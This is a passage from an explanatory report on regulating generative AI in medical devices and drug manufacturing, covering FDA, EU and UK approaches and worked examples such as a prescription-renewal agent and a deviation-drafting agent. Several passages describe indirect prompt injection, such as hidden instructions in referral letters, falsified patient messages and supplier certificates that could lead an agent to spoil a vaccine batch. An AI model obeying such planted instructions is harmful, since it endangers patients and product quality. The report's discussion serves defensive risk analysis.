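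Limiting sales at first would reduce the number of serious errors. If the agent made only 500 renewals in its first month and doctors reviewed all of them, only two or three would contain a serious error, and the chance of noticing the problem would still be about 92%. The trade is therefore much easier to justify if use grows in stages and the company must pass a review before each increase.

Lenz doubts that the FDA will, in practice, accept less evidence before sale in exchange for monitoring afterwards. Earlier guidance already allowed data collected after sale to settle some remaining questions about effectiveness, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to rely on that option. She also thinks the monitoring ideas may need new legal powers, whereas the tests before sale seem to fit existing law. Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past*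 goes further, saying that the approach as a whole would almost certainly require Congress to change the law. If the FDA cannot enforce monitoring, it could give up evidence before sale and get little in return.

A pilot called TEMPO already tests part of the idea. MedTech Dive reports that participating companies can collect data from real use while exempt from the usual premarket authorisation. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through an AI voice agent by phone.

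Companies may want to bring devices to market with less evidence without taking on the monitoring expected in return. MedTech Dive reports that AdvaMed, a trade group for device makers, opposed universal monitoring rules in comments on an earlier FDA request. AdvaMed argued that existing quality rules provide strong mechanisms and that duplicate requirements could harm both safety and innovation. That argument is reasonable for devices that have passed full testing, but not for a device that reached the market with less evidence because its maker promised to monitor it.

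### Who should do the monitoring

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The American Hospital Association announced its comment on 19 October in *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices* (2026). Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that health care provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of their products because, they say, the companies are best equipped to evaluate them.

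The providers have an interest in this answer because it would reduce their work and perhaps their liability. Their argument is sound for testing the model, since only the company can see its settings and planned changes. But the company cannot know that a patient was admitted with a bleed two weeks after a renewal unless the hospital reports it. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should supply products that keep working well, though in her experience they do not always do so, and that hospitals should vet the products and use them responsibly.

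For the renewal agent, the company could run the benchmarks and pay for independent reviews, while hospitals and pharmacies could report injuries and suspicious renewals. A named person at the company should have the duty to stop the product, because one hospital may see only a single case of a fault that affects many.

### When the model developer changes the model

A device maker that builds on another company's model may not control when that model changes. Current quality rules require new checks when the manufacturer changes the device's design, but Lenz points out that a generative product can change or drift without a discrete design change.

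Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a range of options for controlling changes. For a small change, the device maker might only document it in its own quality system, while a larger change might need the FDA's authorisation in advance. In either case, the maker could repeat the original benchmark and compare the results. The FDA also asks how device makers should detect changes by a model developer, for instance through contracts or technical controls.

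Suppose the developer plans to replace the renewal agent's model on 1 March. With notice and a fixed version name, the device maker can test the new model in February and keep using the old one until the new one passes. The maker still needs to rerun its tests regularly, as the heart clinic does, to catch unannounced changes.

The FDA suggests that developers could file confidential information about a model in a voluntary "master file". A device maker could refer to this file in its application with the developer's permission. The file might cover the model's structure, the origin of its training data, known failures, safety measures and promises to announce updates. It would not amount to FDA approval of the model for medical use, and the device maker would still have to prove that its product is safe.

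With the file, developers would not have to reveal trade secrets to every customer. However, the FDA recognizes that developers have limited incentive to disclose anything. Health care may be a small part of a large developer's sales, so device makers might get more information by requiring it in contracts or choosing developers that provide it.

### Questions about agents

The FDA asks whether agents' autonomy, their use of tools and the reduced opportunity for human review call for extra tests or oversight, but it does not propose separate rules for agents. According to Hall Render, agents that coordinate care, handle documentation or contact patients may fall outside device law, but an agent that controls another medical device or takes a clinically significant action could fall within it.

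The FDA asks how chains of actions should affect pass marks. An agent that completes each step of a ten-step task correctly 99% of the time will complete the whole task correctly only about 90% of the time, assuming that errors are independent and uncorrected. A company that tested each step alone could report 99% accuracy on each step for an agent that fails about one task in ten. The benchmark should therefore score complete tasks and record whether the agent noticed and repaired its errors.

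The legal boundary also leaves a security gap. An appointment agent that device law does not cover could copy a false statement from a patient's message into the record, where a regulated renewal agent would later read it. The maker of the renewal agent would have to treat text from the record as untrusted, even if another approved program had written it.

### Duties that already apply in the US

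Until the FDA adopts new policy, generative AI products that count as medical devices must meet the existing device rules. Their makers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, normally within 30 days. A drop in accuracy that has not contributed to an injury might not have to be reported, so incident reports cannot replace routine monitoring.

Since March 2023, Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has applied cybersecurity requirements to new applications for devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The manufacturer must have a plan to find and fix vulnerabilities after the device is sold and to let outside researchers report them. It must also provide security updates, including urgent ones outside the normal schedule, and give the FDA a list of the device's software components.

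These duties are stricter than the voluntary advice to hospitals because the FDA can refuse an application that does not meet them. They are better suited to ordinary software flaws than to prompt injection, which no patch removes. A list of a device's software components also does not indicate how often prompt injection succeeds against it.

The law also lets a device maker obtain advance approval for future changes through a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the changes, how the maker will make and test them, and how they affect the device's risks. If the maker follows the plan, it does not need a new application for each change. The first plans date from 2020, before Congress authorised them. The FDA issued its current guidance on plans for AI devices in 2025.

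A plan suits predictable changes, such as retraining a model on more scans while keeping the same pass marks. Hall Render notes that generative AI is more difficult because a new model can differ in ways that nobody can specify beforehand. A plan for the renewal agent could permit minor updates that pass every test, but require a new application if the agent gained another tool or class of drugs. Approving "any new model that passes" would be risky without also testing for abilities and faults that the old model lacked.

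In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life cycle, including monitoring and cybersecurity. The draft appears not to have been finalized, since Mondaq's overview of the discussion paper cites final guidance on decision support and change plans but none on life cycles. Even if finalized, the guidance would contain only nonbinding recommendations.

### The European Union

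The EU's AI Act sets specific duties for medical AI, although the most important ones do not apply yet. The Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device or a safety component of one, and if device law requires an outside body to assess the device. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment is in this group, so the triage assistant and the renewal agent probably are too. A simple summariser might not be a device.

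The Act adds to device law instead of replacing it:

| Subject | AI Act | Relation to device law |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The provider collects data on performance throughout the system's life; the hospital monitors use and keeps logs for at least six months | The provider can add this to its existing monitoring plan |
| Cybersecurity | Protection against poisoned data and models, deceptive inputs and attacks on confidentiality | Adds AI attacks to general security duties |
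| Serious incidents | A separate report for breaches of fundamental rights | Device law covers injuries, with deadlines of 2 to 15 days |
| Changes | A new assessment after a substantial change, unless the provider planned the change in the first assessment | Device law has its own rules on significant changes |

The Act's cybersecurity duty is more specific than its US counterpart because it explicitly covers inputs an attacker designed to make a model fail. These probably include a referral letter with hidden instructions. But the Act sets no maximum attack success rate, so companies and assessors still have to decide what rate is acceptable.

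Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has also required developers of new general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build on them, with an exception for some open-source models. The FDA's master file, by contrast, would be voluntary. A European device maker therefore has a legal basis for requesting information that an American one must negotiate for, though the documentation does not replace tests of the finished device.

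The EU AI Act's high-risk duties for medical devices were due to start on 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to 2 August 2028, and the Parliament and the Council supported the later date in 2026. The Commission has also proposed removing medical devices from most of the Act's direct high-risk duties and relying on device law instead. Supporters see this as a way to avoid two overlapping assessments. However, the Act's specific duties to protect against attacks on AI systems could disappear unless the EU adds them to device law.

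### The United Kingdom's AI Airlock

The UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, is trying out methods before it finalises its rules. In 2024 it launched the AI Airlock, a programme in which companies, regulators and the health service test AI devices together under supervision. Taking part does not authorise a product for sale.

The first five products included a tool that drafts parts of radiology reports, a language model that answers from clinical guidelines, and a service for monitoring AI across several hospitals. The MHRA used them to examine invented output, explanations for users, and monitoring after sale, three topics that are also central to the FDA's paper. A second round with seven products began in 2025.

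An Airlock trial can reveal practical problems that written comments cannot, such as a hospital being unable to supply the data a monitoring plan requires. It includes only a small number of products, so it is limited in what it can establish about rare errors. Companies also volunteer and receive close support, so the MHRA would need to check whether a method that works in the Airlock also works for a company applying it alone.

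## AI in drug development and manufacturing

Device rules cover software that helps diagnose or treat patients. Drug makers also use AI that patients never encounter, for example to inspect vials or write up production faults. Errors in this work can still harm patients, because one bad batch may reach thousands of them.

### Traceable records and validated software

A patient cannot tell whether a tablet contains the right dose. Testing a tablet usually destroys it, so a manufacturer can test only a sample of each batch. Regulators therefore also control how companies make medicines. Their rules, called good manufacturing practice (GMP), require records of who did each step, when, and with which materials. An inspector should be able to trace a number in a report back to the instrument that measured it.

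Companies must also validate their software, which means using documented tests to show that it does its intended job every time. Hospitals have no equivalent general duty.

Validation works well for a program that calculates batch yield, because the program always returns the same result for the same figures. A language model may answer the same request differently each time. If it summarises a particular production record correctly in 95% of runs, it has an 86% chance (0.95³) of passing three test runs in a row but will still fail about once in 20 uses. Developers can make a model's answers more repeatable, but those answers may still be wrong.

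### The EU's draft Annex 22

The EU's first good manufacturing practice (GMP) guidance specifically on AI is *Annex 22*, a six-page draft from July 2025 by PIC/S, an international network of medicines inspectorates. The European Commission and PIC/S consulted on it until October 2025. They received about 1,300 comments, according to *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* (Pharmaceutical Online, 4 November 2026), a column by the consultant Sachin Bhandari. The European Medicines Agency's (EMA) inspectors' group is revising the text. EMA first expected to finish it by the end of 2026, but its *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting in June, give early 2027 as the publication date. Until then, AI in medicine factories falls under Annex 11, the 2011 general guidance on computerised systems, as European Pharmaceutical Review notes.

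The draft applies to AI in critical tasks, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It allows only models that stay fixed during use and always give the same output for the same input. Generative AI and large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications". Companies may use them for other tasks if qualified staff take responsibility for checking that the outputs are suitable.

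### How much test data a model needs

For models in critical tasks, a specialist in the process must set the pass marks before testing starts. The model must perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the company must first measure how well its staff do the job. The test data must cover common and rare cases, include every relevant subgroup (such as each site or type of defect), and have labels the company has verified. Nobody may use the test data to develop the model. The company must restrict access to the data, log each access and keep no other copies.

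Meeting these requirements can take more test cases than a factory has. Suppose a company wants a fixed model to classify deviations, which are departures from an approved procedure or limit, and its staff recognise 95% of the high-risk ones. To show with 95% confidence that the model does at least as well, the model must correctly identify all of 59 high-risk cases (0.95^59 ≈ 0.048), by the same calculation as for Doctronic's renewals. A site with ten high-risk deviations a year would need about six years of records. If the company treats packaging and sterile filling as separate subgroups, it needs 59 cases for each. The draft advises against using generative AI to create the missing cases.

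### Human review and monitoring in use

A company may test a model less thoroughly if a person makes the final decision. It must then describe that person's responsibility, monitor their training and consistency, and keep records of the reviews. Depending on the risk, staff may have to check every output.

Bhandari describes a case in which checking every output did not catch a systematic error. One of his clients, a European drug maker, built an AI tool that classified deviations and proposed corrective actions. Each classification looked reasonable, and the quality team approved it. A periodic review then showed that the tool had rated every deviation from one site as medium or low risk, although some should have been rated high. The site did packaging, but the tool had learned from a sterile manufacturing site and gave lower ratings when it did not find words such as "sterile". The client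 now requires a formal assessment before anyone uses the tool at a new site.

The pattern appears only over time. If 10% of a site's deviations are normally high risk, a run of ten without a high rating has a 35% chance and would not be a concern, but a run of 60 has a chance of about 0.2%. A packaging site may have fewer serious deviations than other sites, so after such a run staff should re-examine the cases rather than assume that the tool is wrong.

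The draft would require the company to monitor a model's performance regularly and check that new inputs still resemble those it was tested on. The second check could have flagged the packaging site's reports early. The company would also have to assess every change to the model, the surrounding system or the process, and justify any decision not to retest.

### Industry's objections and the regulators' doubts

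The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE, 2025), an industry association, objected to several parts of the draft. It wants companies to be allowed to use generative and continuously learning models in critical tasks if they can justify it and control the risk. It argues that risk is a matter of degree, so two categories, critical and non-critical, are too crude. The draft also does not define "direct impact", which could lead cautious companies to avoid useful tools. ISPE considers many provisions too prescriptive. It would replace routine checks of every output with automatic monitoring that sends unusual results to a specialist.

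The packaging case partly supports ISPE on this last point, because people checked every classification and still missed the fault. But a monitor that looked for unusual individual results would probably have missed it too, since each result looked normal. To find the fault, staff needed to compare results across sites, which a program can do with little computation alongside human review.

The draft excludes language models from critical tasks because their answers can vary. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, adds that they fit poorly with three of its requirements. A company cannot prove that test data are independent if it does not know what data the model was trained on. A model may construct its reasons for an answer afterwards, and its probabilities do not measure whether a statement is true. A company could partly solve the first problem by testing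 the model on confidential records created after its training ended, but the other two are harder to solve.

The regulators are now reconsidering the exclusion of generative AI. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* (2026) reports that the consultation suggested support for allowing it, and that an expert workshop on possible safeguards took place on 30 June and 1 July. EMA asked whether safeguards can reliably stop invented data, whether they keep working after a model update, and whether some decisions are too critical for any combination of safeguards and human oversight. It was particularly concerned about processes where a fault is hard to detect but can seriously harm patients. A company would need test results to answer these questions, including the number of errors its safeguards missed.

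### The FDA's credibility framework

The US FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) proposes a way to judge AI that produces evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The FDA would judge a model's output for one specific use rather than the model in general (Faegre Drinker, 2025). The January 2025 draft is still the latest version and is not binding. IntuitionLabs' *FDA Draft Guidance on AI in Drug Development Explained* (2026) still described it as a draft in late October 2026.

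Suppose a company wants a model to decide which trial participants need overnight observation after their first dose. The seven steps would be:

1. State the question: who needs observation?
2. Define the model's role, including any other evidence that doctors will use.
3. Assess the risk from the model's influence on the decision and the consequences of a wrong one.
4. Plan tests that match this risk.
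5. Carry out the plan.
6. Record the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is good enough for this use.

A model that alone decides which trial participants go home has high influence, and a missed reaction could kill someone. The same model carries less risk and needs less evidence if a doctor also examines every participant. ISPE wants the EU to take a similar graded approach. If the evidence for a model is too weak, the company can add safeguards, change its approach or reject the model, according to Troutman Pepper Locke (2025). For models that change over time, the FDA recommends a maintenance plan that sets out what the company will measure and how often.

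The framework leaves out drug discovery and purely operational uses, such as writing a submission. An agent that summarises trial results for the FDA would fall outside it, even though it could misstate the results. In RAPS's *Experts call on FDA to provide greater clarity*, Tala Fakhouri, who was the FDA's contact person for the draft, describes another gap. Some AI in trials and factories never appears in a submission, but inspectors can still examine it, and she would like more guidance on such uses. *Stakeholders seek clarity in FDA's AI in regulatory decision-making draft guidance* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that companies also asked the FDA to address generative AI and the division of responsibility between drug makers and AI vendors.

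More guidance may follow. RAPS's *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* lists a planned document on checking AI-based software in drug manufacturing and clinical trials. The timing is uncertain because the FDA's commissioner and chief AI officer have left, although the acting commissioner has called AI a top priority (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*).

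### The warning letter to Purolea

On 2 April 2026, the FDA issued a warning letter (*Purolea Cosmetics Lab*, 2026) to a homeopathic drug maker in Livonia, Michigan, that had relied on AI agents for its quality documents. The FDA had inspected the factory from 28 to 30 October 2025.

The owner told the investigators that she used AI agents to help the company comply with FDA rules. The agents had created product specifications, procedures and master production records, which define how to make each drug. The FDA cited the company for not adequately reviewing these documents. The company had also sold drugs without process validation, the evidence that a production process reliably yields a good product. When the investigators pointed this out, the owner replied that she had not known about the requirement because the AI agent never told her about it.

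The investigators also found insects and filth in the factory. The company had released finished products without testing them for microbes, had not properly tested its ingredients, and had not made sure that anyone reviewed batch records before release. It was selling unapproved products for shingles and genital herpes.

Purolea had stopped production by the time of the letter, but some of its products were still on the market. The FDA asked how the company would verify their quality and gave it 15 working days to respond. If Purolea resumes production and uses AI for GMP work, an authorised person in its quality unit, which approves or rejects products and procedures, must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent".

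According to DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026), a warning letter was the FDA's first citation of a drug maker for improper reliance on AI. NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026) counts the same letter as the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI. Both can be right, because a letter can mention AI without citing a drug maker for relying on it.

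The FDA applied existing rules and would have found most of the violations even if the manufacturer had not used AI. The case is therefore weak evidence of how well agents write quality documents for a competent manufacturer. It does show that reviewers need to know the rules themselves, because someone who checked only the agent's documents might not have noticed that process validation was missing.

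The FDA did not specify how thorough a review must be. National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) suggests that companies could review less as a tool proves more reliable, but warns that quality staff have little reason to reduce review while they may be held responsible for violations. The EU's draft explicitly allows a similar trade-off between testing and review, but not for language models in critical tasks.

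### An agent drafts a deviation report

Suppose a cold room for vaccines must stay between 2 and 8 °C. The product's stability data allow up to 60 minutes above 8 °C. One night the room is too warm for 107 minutes, and the next morning an LLM agent drafts the deviation report. The records might look like this invented example:

| Time | Entry | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| 02:14 | Sensor 7 rises above 8 °C | Start of the deviation, from the original data |
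| 04:01 | Sensor 7 returns to 8 °C | End of the deviation, after 107 minutes |
| 07:30 | An operator opens deviation 118 and puts the batch on hold | The hold does not depend on the agent |
| 07:42 | The agent reads the sensor file, batch record and storage procedure | Exact inputs, with model and instruction versions |
| 07:43 | Draft 1: "47 minutes, low risk" | The agent's original text, saved unchanged |
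| 09:10 | The investigator corrects it to 107 minutes, high risk, and gives the reason | Who changed what, and why |
| 11:25 | The quality unit approves the final report | Who takes responsibility |

The agent's draft report gave the duration as 47 minutes instead of 1 hour 47 minutes. If the company had relied on the draft, it could have released a damaged vaccine. The investigator found the error by opening the sensor file. An ordinary program, rather than the agent, could insert the duration into the report, as Kearns proposed for X-ray results.

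The investigator signs the report to confirm that the facts match the original records, and the quality reviewer signs to approve the conclusion and the corrective action. The agent's account can save drafts but cannot sign a report or release a batch. The company has to keep the agent's first draft because the model might produce a different one if run again, and the supplier may later withdraw that version of the model.

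The agent's role determines whether the EU's draft would permit it. Writing the text could count as non-critical if people use the original records to decide the risk rating and what happens to the batch. If the agent's rating decided whether to hold the batch, it would be hard to deny that the agent directly affects product quality.

### When the supplier updates the model

Scilife, which sells quality-management software, gives the example of a vial inspection system whose supplier replaces the detection model in a routine update. The screen looks the same, but the drug manufacturer is no longer using the version it validated. Under the current Annex 11, the manufacturer already has to treat this as a controlled change.

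For the deviation agent, the company could proceed as follows:

1. Keep using the old version while the quality unit records what will change and which tasks it affects.
2. Run the new version several times on past deviations from every site, and compare the drafts with the approved reports.
3. Have the quality unit approve or reject the change in writing.
4. Record the new version in every later report, and compare the first month's risk ratings with earlier ones.

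Signed reports stay as they are. But if the test exposes a fault that the old version shared, such as dropping hours, staff must check earlier reports and possibly batches already on sale. The first step works only if the supplier gives notice of changes and keeps the old version available, so the company should require both in the contract. The company also needs regular fixed tests, like the heart clinic's, to catch unannounced changes.

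### Tampering, trade secrets and connected equipment

The EU's draft Annex 22 addresses tampering more directly than theft. It requires companies to be able to detect unauthorised changes to a model and to protect its test data. At its workshop, EMA asked whether Annex 22 needs further rules against tampering and unauthorised access, or whether Annex 11 already covers them. It also asked how companies can check suppliers, see changes and carry out independent audits when the model and its safeguards run in another company's cloud.

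A stolen production recipe would not directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, so the risk of leaking one does not by itself make an AI tool "critical". The deviation agent reads batch records, which can reveal trade secrets. It may also read suppliers' certificates, which an attacker could use for indirect prompt injection. The heart clinic's limits on records and outgoing messages would also suit this agent.

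Drug makers also send trial data to regulators when they apply for approval. Bilodeau reports that in December 2025 the FDA announced plans to expand its use of agents in premarket reviews and inspections. Drug makers cannot test those agents themselves, so they depend on the FDA to protect the data.

Agents connected to equipment can do physical damage. If the deviation agent could change the cold room's temperature setting, malicious instructions in a certificate might lead it to spoil a batch. The agent only needs to read the sensor file, so the company should give it no access to the controls.
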